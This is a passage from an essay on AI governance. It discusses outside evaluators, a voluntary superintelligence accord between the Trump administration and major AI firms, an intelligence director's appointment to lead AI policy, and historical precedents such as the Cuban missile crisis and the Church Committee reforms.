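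Outside evaluators could make it harder for a few executives to hide what their systems can do. They would be a stronger check if companies could not dismiss them and if they could publish their findings. Getting companies to slow down together is harder, because each one gains if it keeps going while the others slow down.

Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*). It addresses the danger of unchecked executives more than the danger of an unchecked president. Two weeks earlier, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Axios,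 *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*), which would make the public's safety depend on whoever holds the office.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. An official with access to secret information may be better able to spot a dangerous project. But the appointment brings AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies, whose work the public cannot easily inspect. Whether it increases or reduces oversight of AI depends on Clayton's legal powers and on how far Congress can question him.

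None of these leaders became an extremist in 2026. Their decisions were mostly voluntary, however, and the same people could reverse them.

### Crises that led to reform

Frightened leaders sometimes agree to limits they would have rejected before. In October 1962 Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came close to nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. The following summer they set up a direct line between their governments and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Both men had led their countries throughout the crisis and came out of it more willing to cooperate.

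Organizations can also prepare for threats. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends methods such as crew resource management, which airlines use to train junior crew to speak up and captains to listen. AI companies could similarly give safety staff the right to challenge an executive during an emergency.

Reform of the security services has taken longer. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the FBI and the CIA, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. It found that some abuses had begun more than twenty years earlier. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, required court approval for many wiretaps in national security cases. These reforms depended on journalists who could publish secrets and on a Congress that could demand documents.
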